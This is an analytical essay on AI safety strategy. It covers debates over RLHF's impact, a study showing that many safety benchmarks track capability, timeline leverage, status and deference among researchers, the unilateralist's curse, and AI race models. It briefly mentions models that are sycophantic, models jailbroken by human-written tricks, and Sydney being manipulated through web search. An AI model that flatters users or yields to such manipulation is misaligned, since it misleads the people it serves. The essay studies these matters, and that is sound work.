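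A few weeks after the essay appeared, Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment in Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that one commenter guessed had been trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sydney behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. If both were right, human feedback had made the difference between a viable product and a failure. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly, since other models trained without the method did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it. With these other possible explanations, nobody could tell how much difference human feedback had made.

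Christiano also said that somebody would have developed the method anyway. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter replied that his work must then have been neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. That is right, but it applies equally to benefits and harms. If others would have developed the method two years later, Christiano can claim credit only for what researchers learned from having it early, and is responsible only for the acceleration this caused. A researcher judges her own work too leniently if she says "others would have done it" about the harm but not about the good. Habryka remembered people defending the work, years before, by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano said he had always expected someone to do it.

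Some of what Christiano wrote counted against his own work, and it deserves extra weight, as other admissions against interest do. Debate and similar methods turned out to need language models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have left human feedback to others and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thought the strongest argument against his work was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all.

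### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers could avoid some of these disputes if they could measure safety separately from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing benchmarks do this. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

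A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0% would mean that they were unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
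| Questions used in research on supervising AI smarter than its supervisors | GPQA | 78% |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written tricks | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the math sections of the two main American college entrance tests, which are meant to measure similar things, correlate at about 82%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

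A small change in how researchers score a property can matter. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score, which also improves when a model gets more answers right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The other measure, which is based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20% correlation. A team using the Brier score could honestly report a large improvement in calibration when its new model had mainly learned more facts.

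They suggested three ways safetywashing happens. First, people tend to count anything a well-known safety team publishes as safety research. Second, companies want to look responsible. Third, researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. None of these requires anyone to lie, and the first and third fit Dickens's worry about researchers who like machine learning.

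A high correlation with capability means that larger models are likely to improve on the benchmark anyway, so a safety researcher who works on it may remove little risk that would have remained without her. Ren and colleagues recommended working on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy. But a high correlation doesn't show that work on a problem is worthless or that it makes models more capable. A low correlation doesn't prove that the work is valuable either, since a benchmark that measures nothing important can also be unrelated to capability.

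The figures are also dated, because the models in the study included Llama 3 and other systems much weaker than today's. Ren and colleagues noted that some benchmarks which may once have measured something separate from general capabilities no longer did. They left out areas without established benchmarks, including research on understanding what happens inside models. They also compared different models with one another, which doesn't show what a particular safety method achieves. To find that out, a researcher would have to apply the method to one model and compare it with an unchanged copy.

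Even that experiment would only measure behaviour in a test, while safety research is supposed to lower the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. Counting real incidents wouldn't show whether the research worked, because nobody knows how many would have happened without it. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates of takeover risk under different plans are closer to what needs measuring, but they are his judgements, and they compare whole strategies for the world rather than individual research projects.

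### Which future to work for

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), from the research group Forethought, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" is how much good a person's safety work would do if a given date turned out to be right. Many people assume that the earliest date offers the most leverage, because the risk would be higher and fewer people would be working on it.

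Forethought points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. The value of the work is therefore

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Even without a takeover, a few people might seize power, a war or pandemic might cause lasting damage, or society might commit too early to bad values. Two researchers, Mia and Will, each guessed the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, Mia's results were 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and Will's were 0.044 and 0.068. To achieve as much as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by about 30% more using Mia's figures, or about 50% more using Will's.

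Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold, since a crisis in 2027 would leave little time to train anyone else. It advises funders to focus on scenarios where AI arrives closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, may achieve most if AI arrives in 2045, because humanity would then be more likely to have avoided a takeover.

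These conclusions are convenient for the people they apply to. Researchers who can do technical work now hear that doing it now is valuable, and a funder who holds shares in AI companies may take the advice as a reason to hold them for longer. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but it depends on the weakest step in the argument. Forethought calculated how much better researchers would have to do in the 2027 case, but it didn't estimate how much better they would do, saying only that it found it "plausible" that some would do well enough.

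The bar depends on figures that Mia called "illegible guesses". She put the chance that people with good enough values hold power at 57% for 2027 and 65% for 2035. She put the chance that society then avoids serious mistakes in working out and combining those values at 50% for 2027 and 55% for 2035. If she had given 2027 the same two figures as 2035, the bar would have fallen from about 30% to 4%. The note also miscalculates the result for 2045 as 0.14, when Mia's inputs multiply to about 0.16, and this exaggerates the advantage of 2035 over 2045.

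Forethought acknowledges that its estimates could have put 2027 ahead if they had been made on a different day, and that writing them down had already changed the researchers' minds. They had expected later dates to look better, but had not fully considered that China might have more influence by then, which they thought would make the future worse on average. Someone who agreed with the researchers about AI safety but not about China could reach a different answer.

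The leverage of work aimed at each date also has to be multiplied by the chance that automation happens then. If automation by the end of 2027 is twice as likely as automation around 2035, work aimed at 2027 is the better choice even if it achieves only about 65–77% as much risk reduction as work aimed at 2035. A researcher who wants to spend the next year training models can therefore conclude that work aimed at 2027 is better by judging an early date more likely, even if she accepts all of Forethought's other figures.

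## How status and deference shape beliefs about AI

Most safety researchers rely on forecasters they respect to estimate when AI will automate AI research, rather than working it out themselves. They also discuss the question with colleagues whose approval they want. Relying on people who know more is often sensible, but wanting approval can distort what a researcher says, believes or dares to ask.

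### Saying, believing and avoiding

People sometimes say things to earn respect, whatever they privately think. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the culture of the AI industry, told 80,000 Hours that an executive who cares little about AI safety might pretend to care a lot, because many of the best researchers care about it and would otherwise work elsewhere.

People also come to believe things because respected people believe them. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives an example in a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment. Holden Karnofsky, who later directed Open Philanthropy's first grants for AI safety, heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007. He wasn't persuaded, and later explained that his main reason was MIRI's lack of "impressive endorsements from people with relevant-seeming expertise". He changed his mind after prominent people praised *Superintelligence*,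 Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, which had been making the case for years. Karnofsky was sincere throughout, and an expert's endorsement is some evidence, so if he made a mistake, it was giving endorsements too much weight.

Finally, people avoid questions that would lower their standing. In *What just happened?*, part of the same retrospective, Ngo describes rereading an old post about why alignment researchers so rarely challenged AI companies. He found he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that researchers are also afraid to propose very unusual ideas, partly because they imagine MIRI has already tried them and failed without writing it up.

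Asking people in private may reveal that they were only pretending to agree, but those who have adopted a respected person's view will give the same answer they give in public. Avoidance is the hardest to notice because it leaves no wrong answer to correct.

### "Doomer" as an insult

Sun says that in Silicon Valley, being called a "doomer" damages a person's standing more than any other label. Supporters of faster AI apply it to people who want to slow or regulate it. The label works as an insult because most factions there believe technological progress made people prosperous, so a doomer sounds like someone who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Sun was talking mainly about investors and start-up founders. She thinks the label matters less inside the AI companies, where many people share the doomers' fears.

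Some founders compete to sound irresponsible, which Sun calls "vice signalling". She mentions Mechanize, which promises to automate all human work, and Cluely, a start-up with the slogan "Cheat on everything". She worries that impressionable young people will avoid safety work if carefulness looks timid.

Equity in a frontier company, by contrast, is highly prized. According to a half-serious local joke, once machines do most of the work, anyone who doesn't own part of an AI company will belong to a "permanent underclass". Sun thinks few people believe this literally, but she has met many young workers who joined AI companies because they feared something like it. Sun's friend, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that about half of her fellow students had decided to finish early and join AI companies, and had chosen research topics to help them get hired.

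Money explains part of this, since a student who expects machines to replace her has good reason to want a financial stake in them. But Sun also describes differences in respect that money doesn't explain. Technical safety work carries prestige among AI researchers, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have warned about AI. Journalists who take the risk of extinction seriously risk mockery from other journalists, who may call them shills for Anthropic. If she is right, people who worry about AI have both social and financial reasons to do technical work at a company instead of scrutinising companies from outside.

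Sun's evidence comes from living in San Francisco and talking to many people there, often off the record. That is a good way to learn which words people use as insults, but it can't show how many of them would have chosen other jobs if the insults had been different. Her interviewer suspected that the more extreme remarks were posturing. Sun agreed that some were, but thought that joking this way let people express fears they would be embarrassed to state plainly.

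### Respect for doubt

Safety communities respect people for different things. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has written about AI risk for many years on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of the subject. He described the forum as a "bubble-within-a-bubble" whose members gain status by showing that other people have not been careful or sceptical enough. He cited his own repeated accusations that Yudkowsky and academic philosophers were overconfident. He still thought the forum had found the right way to make moral progress, but he admitted that its status game must look as absurd to outsiders as any other.

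Another member doubted that finding fault brought people so much respect. He argued that people mostly gain respect by writing full posts, and that it is hard to write a good post that only points out somebody's carelessness. Dai answered that several of his own early posts had done this, although the most respect went to people who had new ideas and defended them carefully.

A community that rewards doubt should be less prone to overconfidence, but it may also discourage useful ideas that people cannot yet defend. Ngo told Dai that he attributed his own productivity partly to being less careful than other people, and that he reached his better ideas by first proposing half-formed ones.

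A group that rewards doubt can also end up rewarding pessimism. If its members expect catastrophe, criticising a company's safety claims looks rigorous, while criticising a warning may look complacent. Ngo thinks the early LessWrong community treated informal arguments for AI risk as much more decisive than they were, which is consistent with such a reward. Dai's scepticism, however, did not consistently favour alarm or reassurance. He criticised MIRI's plans when most of the forum supported them, and he refused to invest in Anthropic when few others on the forum objected to doing so.

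### Dai's argument about moral decisions

Dai thinks status games distort decisions that matter morally. He argues that people strongly want to do things that look good to others, but have little motive to search their plans for hidden flaws, especially flaws that will appear only years later or that the people they want to impress would never notice. For example, someone who founds an AI company to make the technology safer wins praise immediately. If the company sets off a race, the harm comes later and many other people share the blame.

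He also thinks status helps explain why moral beliefs differ so much between communities, and why some communities become extreme without any new evidence or argument. On Forethought's podcast, he has discussed how status games distort conversations about the future of AI. But he doubts that people could stop caring about status. He also doubts that they should, because caring about it is part of what makes them behave well.

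### Bad incentives or bad strategists

Ngo's retrospective led to a disagreement with Dai about why the alignment field had failed. Ngo argues that its members planned to make alignment advance faster than capabilities, but mostly achieved the opposite. People worried about AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, scale up language models and develop the methods behind ChatGPT.

*What just happened?* puts much of the blame on incentives and fear. Researchers could nearly always imagine a future in which the work they wanted to do reduced the risk, and they were too afraid of criticising powerful people to expose one another's bad reasoning. Ngo also describes a habit of treating an outcome as inevitable and then doing a great deal to bring it about. When Altman first proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would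 be good if someone other than Google did it first.

Dai replied that Ngo had given too little weight to "humans being really bad at strategy and philosophy" in general. His main example was MIRI, which Ngo had presented as a victim of other people's obsession with prestige. For years MIRI had planned to build its own self-improving AI with good values, using a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that plan.

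Ngo asked how Dai knew that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed out that MIRI had stated it around 2013 and, as far as he could find, had not clearly withdrawn it until much later. Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had also told him that it was recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo's stronger defence was that the plan would fail harmlessly, because MIRI wanted to understand intelligent agents in theory before building one and would not have built anything dangerous if the theory didn't work out.

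MIRI's warnings may have had more effect than its plan. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one commenter considered the two separately and had mixed feelings about the warnings, which had probably brought advanced AI closer but had also helped create the field of alignment. One reader of Ngo's retrospective thought that perhaps nobody had made a serious mistake. In that reader's view, making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, and once more people knew how important AGI could be, some were bound to race towards it.

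If incentives caused the field's failures, its mistakes should mostly favour whatever brought money, influence or prestige, and people who stood to gain little should have made fewer of them. If people are just bad at strategy, the mistakes should show no such pattern, and poor outsiders should have done no better than rich funders. Most of Ngo's examples are mistakes that favoured building AI and gaining power, but he chose the examples, so they may not be representative. MIRI had little money or conventional prestige, yet Dai thinks it chose a bad plan, which supports his view that people are bad at strategy. But Dai has also said that Yudkowsky was playing a game that rewards heroism, so MIRI had incentives too.

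Both explanations fit what Ngo later said about himself. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he called it a significant mistake to have accepted an offer from Resolution, an alignment organisation, without thinking harder about how joining might do harm. He had often written that people in his circles avoid thinking about how incentives skew their judgement, but then failed to think about this in his own case.

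The exchange may also have illustrated the reward for doubt that Dai had described. Dai's reply became the most upvoted comment on the retrospective, even though some voters marked disagreement with its claims about MIRI. Ngo was frustrated because he thought the reply barely engaged with his argument.

### What "status" would have to predict

Dai and Ngo also disagree about why Altman and Musk started an AI company. Dai thinks both men wanted power and status, and that their distrust of Google was a cover for wanting to be the hero who saves the world. Ngo thinks ambition that strong usually comes from fear and other emotional problems. The two men's known actions seem consistent with both explanations.

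One critic told Dai that people use "status" as a magic word that can explain anything, and rarely define it. The critic said they count even silence about status as evidence that it is real, because they treat the silence as self-deception. Dai admitted that the subject was not well studied and said he would like this to change. Another participant offered ordinary explanations for the behaviour that puzzled Dai, saying that moral beliefs vary because people grow up in different cultures, and that a group can become more extreme because its moderates leave, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

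Researchers can test this idea by changing who will see people's answers. Suppose a researcher asks 200 members of safety groups to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and tells a randomly chosen half that she will publish their answers with their names. If the average is 30% among people who expect to be named and 20% among the others, expecting to be named raises the estimate by about 10 points. Sun's account predicts that start-up investors would instead give lower estimates when they expect to be named. If names made no difference in either group, people would not be adjusting their answers to earn respect, and this part of the status theory would be wrong.

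This test would miss people who sincerely believe something because a respected person does. To detect them, a researcher can show people the same work under different names. Huber and colleagues (2022) did this with a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the co-author's name. A researcher could run the same experiment with an essay on AI risk, using Yudkowsky's name, LeCun's and a stranger's.

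A secret ballot could reveal which questions people avoid. For example, a safety group could vote on whether to discuss its main funder's possible mistakes. If members would vote yes in secret but not by a show of hands, they are probably protecting their standing or their grants.

Sun's interviews come close to such a test. Almost everyone she spoke to at the AI companies told her, off the record, that they had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old about the future. But she didn't ask a similar group the same question on the record, so we can't tell how much the promise of privacy changed their answers.

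### Counting one judgement twice

Deference can mislead people even if nobody cares about status. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Alan studies it and says it is. He would say so 80% of the time if it was dangerous and 20% if it wasn't, so his verdict has a Bayes factor of 4 and should raise Carla's estimate to 80%. Then Beth, who trusts Alan, tells Carla the system is dangerous. If Carla treats this as a second study, she multiplies by 4 again and reaches odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. But Beth has only repeated Alan's view, so Carla should have stayed at 80%.

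The error grows quickly with the number of followers. If five people repeat Alan's verdict and Carla counts all six verdicts as independent, her odds become 4⁶ to 1, and she is more than 99.9% sure because of one study. Alan may then hear that everybody agrees with him and become more confident too, although they are only repeating his own judgement.

Most followers do some checking, so their agreement is some evidence. Suppose Beth always agrees with Alan when he is right and catches half of his mistakes. The chance that both of them call the system dangerous is then 80% if it is dangerous and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% if it isn't. Their joint verdict therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 8, which takes Carla to 89%. Beth's agreement doubles the odds, whereas an independent study would quadruple them.

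The same problem affects averages of forecasts. If n equally reliable forecasters make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more forecasters of the same kind could never bring the total above 2.

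One reader of Ngo's retrospective expected AI to be able to improve itself within ten years, and gave three reasons: the AI Futures Project's forecasts, METR's graph of time horizons and personal experience of watching AI improve. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also rely on METR's graph, so the first two reasons overlap, and listing them let anyone see the overlap.

*The problem of graceful deference* recommends this kind of openness. It suggests that people can keep deferring but should say "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X" when that is the reason. Listeners can then respond to one man's opinion instead of an apparent consensus, and check whether he actually holds it. The essay argues that most efforts to reduce existential risk assume AGI will arrive within ten years, and that fewer people have independently reached this view than it seems.

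### Seeing other people's guesses

Lorenz and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of letting people see each other's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the country had in a year, and paid them for accurate answers. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some students saw their group members' estimates or the group's average, and the rest saw neither.

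When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. The range of answers sometimes narrowed so much that the truth ended up near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident, as though agreement showed they were right.

This could mislead an official. In a hypothetical example, three experts separately predict that an AI milestone is 6, 12 and 18 years away, and the correct answer is 10. After seeing each other's predictions, they move to 11, 12 and 13. Their average is still 12, two years too late, but their range no longer includes the correct answer. An official who treats the range as a measure of uncertainty would therefore stop preparing for the milestone to arrive in 10 years.

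The experts' individual estimates have nevertheless become more accurate on average. Their errors were 4, 2 and 8 years and are now 1, 2 and 3 years, so the average error has fallen from 4.7 years to 2. Anyone who can consult only one of them is better off asking after they have compared notes. Seeing other people's estimates can therefore improve individual beliefs while making the group a worse guide to how uncertain the answer is.

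The students in Lorenz's study exchanged only numbers and had no special knowledge. AI researchers also exchange reasons, and a good reason can move a whole group closer to the truth. People also don't always converge. Koçak and colleagues noted that opposing experts on AI risk still hardly agreed after working together for months. Lorenz's result is probably more relevant within a single camp, where people trust each other's estimates enough to copy them.

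### When ignoring experts is the error

A person who refuses to defer has to rely on her own guess, which may be much worse. Suppose a new official's estimates of when some kind of AI will arrive are typically 20 years out, and a specialist's are 10 years out. If their errors are independent and lean neither early nor late, the official can halve her typical error by adopting the specialist's date. Splitting the difference sounds more balanced, but gives a typical error of

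√(0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 10²) ≈ 11.2 years

which is slightly worse than copying the specialist. She would do best to give the specialist's date four-fifths of the weight, which brings the error down to about 8.9 years.

Even a biased specialist can be worth copying. If this one's guesses are also 15 years too early on average, his typical error rises to √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18 years, still less than the official's 20. She could do better by correcting for the bias if she knew its size, but evidence that he is biased is not enough reason to go back to her own guess.

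It is harder to find out who is better informed about the particular question. In the 2010s, leading machine learning researchers knew more than anyone about building AI systems, but few had thought seriously about AGI. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about the dangers of AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Anyone who waited, as Karnofsky did, for such people to endorse MIRI's concerns was relying on experts in a neighbouring subject.

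Ngo thinks MIRI understood the importance of AGI long before most academics, but he also writes in *What just happened?* that events have vindicated Christiano, who expected AI to improve much more gradually than MIRI's Yudkowsky did. By Ngo's account, someone in 2015 would have been right to trust Yudkowsky over most professors about whether AGI deserved attention, but Christiano over Yudkowsky about how suddenly it would arrive.

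## Why the most confident actor often decides

Finding the right expert helps only if the people with the power to act trust that expert too. If several companies could each release a dangerous AI system alone, the most optimistic company decides for everyone, even if all the others judge the danger better.

### Five developers and one release

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, wants what is best for everyone, and acts on her own estimate of whether the step would do good.

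Suppose five developers have each built a model that would do more harm than good if anyone released it. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten developers it would be 65%. None of them needs to be greedy, and their individual estimates needn't lean either way.

Bostrom and colleagues give a more general version. If the true value of a step is V, which is below zero, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

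1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(−V) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the step look good. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a person acting alone goes ahead 16% of the time. Four people produce at least one mistaken decision about 50% of the time, and five about 58%. The optimiser's curse misleads one person choosing among many projects, whereas here many people judge one project and the highest estimate wins.

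One historical case is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse applies most clearly to a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because others can copy them and the developer can't take them back. A company that only sells access to a model can withdraw that access, so a mistake may do less harm.

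### When anyone can refuse

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. Suppose five governments must all ratify an AI treaty that would make the world safer, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one refuses is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from an honest, unusually pessimistic estimate of the resolution's effects.

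The table applies three decision rules to the five developers, each of which wrongly judges a release 10% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any developer can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The unilateralist's curse biases outcomes towards building where one company can release a model alone, and towards inaction where a law or treaty needs everyone's consent, so it isn't a general argument for caution. A voluntary pause also needs everyone's consent, so one company that wrongly thinks the pause is harmful can ruin it by carrying on.

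### Errors that developers share

AI developers hire from the same universities, read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are probably not independent. If all five developers relied on one test and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to 10%. But a majority vote would then be wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.9%.

A mixture of shared and independent errors is more realistic. Suppose a flaw in a common test has a 5% chance of misleading all five developers, and each also makes enough independent errors to bring its total error rate to 10%. At least one developer would release the harmful model 27.5% of the time, and a majority would vote to release it 5.1% of the time. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also remove most of the benefit of consulting the others.

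Errors that lean in one direction are a separate problem. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that if everyone is too optimistic, even one person acting alone may well do something very harmful. The curse can do some good when everyone is too pessimistic, since the least pessimistic person may be closest to the truth.

### Conforming, and what it costs

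Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can start by sharing their evidence. If they still disagree, each can allow for the possibility that she is the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of the model, a person alone would act on any estimated value above zero, but each person in a group of two should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each in a group of four only on estimates above 1.

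The adjustment can be drastic. Suppose a developer starts at 50% on whether a release would do good, and its own tests, which are right 90% of the time, are favourable. It then learns that four equally reliable developers have independently judged the release harmful. The odds that it would do good are

9 ÷ 9⁴ = 1 to 729

The developer should not draw this conclusion just because nobody else has released such a model, since others may not have built one yet.

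People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

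The main objection to the principle of conformity is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that, historically, the principle might have done more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They also suggest that scholars used to be far too deferential, and that the curse may have corrected for this. If AI researchers still defer too much to their employers or to colleagues they admire, more conformity could worsen their judgment.

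The result of a majority vote depends on who gets to vote. Daniel Ellsberg would probably have kept the Pentagon Papers secret if he had followed the majority of officials with access to them, but he might still have published them if he had also counted the public's likely opinion. A vote among those able to build frontier AI would exclude organisations that chose not to develop that ability because they thought frontier AI too dangerous, which would tilt the result towards building.

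The 2013 version adds that the principle helps already powerful groups coordinate. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. An agreement among the leading AI companies to slow down raises the same worry.

### The case for a responsible leader

The curse assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Many people at AI companies disagree, because they think a careful company would build superintelligence more safely than a careless one. The commenter kouteiheika quotes what appears to be Anthropic's own description of its strategy as "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

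According to a comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, such a company could use the standing its lead gives it to press for good laws. It could also take cheap safety and security measures that its replacement wouldn't, and show the rest of the industry how little they cost. An employee might therefore support a risky decision that keeps the company in business, because its bankruptcy would shift power to somebody worse.

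At its best, the argument is a claim about numbers. Joining the race lowers the overall risk if

increase in the chance of leading × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by racing

Suppose superintelligence would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if a rival built it first and a 20% risk if the careful company did. If joining the race raises the careful company's chance of being first from 20% to 50%, it removes 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points of risk. Joining is worthwhile if the extra competition adds less than that. But if the company's own risk is really 27%, joining removes only 0.9 points, so a modest error in the company's estimate of its own risk can change whether joining is worthwhile.

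In a discussion on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, one defender of Anthropic told critics to produce a numerical model showing that supporting the company was a bad bet, or admit they were confused. The demand is fair, but supporters need a model too. Nobody has measured how careful each company would be when it mattered, or how much one more competitor speeds up the others.

The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is also an estimate, and companies can influence whether it comes true. One critic guessed that Anthropic would have had about a 10% chance of coordinating meaningfully with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried. He thought the company should have hired professional negotiators to work on this full time.

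### When every company thinks its rivals are worse

The commenter who set out the responsible-leader argument also worried that so many people at so many companies believe it about their own employer, when they can't all work for the most careful company.

If five AI companies differ in how careful they are, four can truthfully say that they are more careful than the least careful one. But whether a company's withdrawal would make the world safer depends on who would gain from it. If the second most careful company closed, the world would probably become safer if its staff and customers went to the most careful company, and more dangerous if they went to the least careful.

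Suppose three companies each expect to remove 3 points of risk by joining the race, and each admits that the extra competition adds 2, so each expects to reduce risk by 1 point overall. If they are equally careful, it makes no difference which of them leads, and together they add 6 points of risk. Even if one of them is right about itself and achieves the full 3-point reduction it expected, total risk still rises by 3 points.

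The unilateralist's curse makes such mistakes more likely. Anyone with enough money and talent can start an AI company, so the people who do will tend to be those who most overestimate how much safer they would make the world. The people most worried about extinction can also race the fastest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which people who trust their own safety work more than their rival's become more willing to move first as the catastrophe they fear gets worse.

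The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, describes a camp whose members think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first. Amodei has proposed that democracies form an "entente" to secure a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, partly by controlling its supply chain. *The Hopium Wars* replies that if the United States races China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". *Against racing to AGI* argues that such a race would make nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less effective, and that winning would bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect. But someone can accept that a race is dangerous and still think that losing to an authoritarian government would be worse.

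Wei Dai has opposed this reasoning ever since it was a plan to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. One researcher replied that the world does need to race to solve alignment, in the sense of working together as fast as possible rather than competing, and can try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. A critic answered that building a friendly AI needn't be the main plan even if it has to come first. The critic said OpenAI had drifted from ensuring that AGI benefits everyone to wanting to be the company that builds it.

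The researcher's defence works well for alignment methods that anyone can use. It is weaker for a company that funds its safety work by selling increasingly capable models, because that company has to keep up with its rivals. *Have we already lost?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has substantially loosened its policy on dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company can become less cautious during a race. It also says that xAI has plausibly broken its own policy, which supports the view that some companies are more careful than others.

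### How rivalry lowers caution

Companies might take too much risk even if they judged everything correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

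In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The team also had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, so the cut costs it ε ÷ n in extra disaster risk. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

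or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams accept a 50% chance of disaster and five accept 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk at all, while five still accept 60%.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals with μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team has more reason to cut corners if it learns that it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind.

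These results rest on strong assumptions. Exactly one team wins, and every unit of safety reduces progress by the same amount. The teams choose their safety level once, with no regulator and no chance to respond to one another. A commenter on *AI arms race* objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all, so cutting safety would not always help them win.

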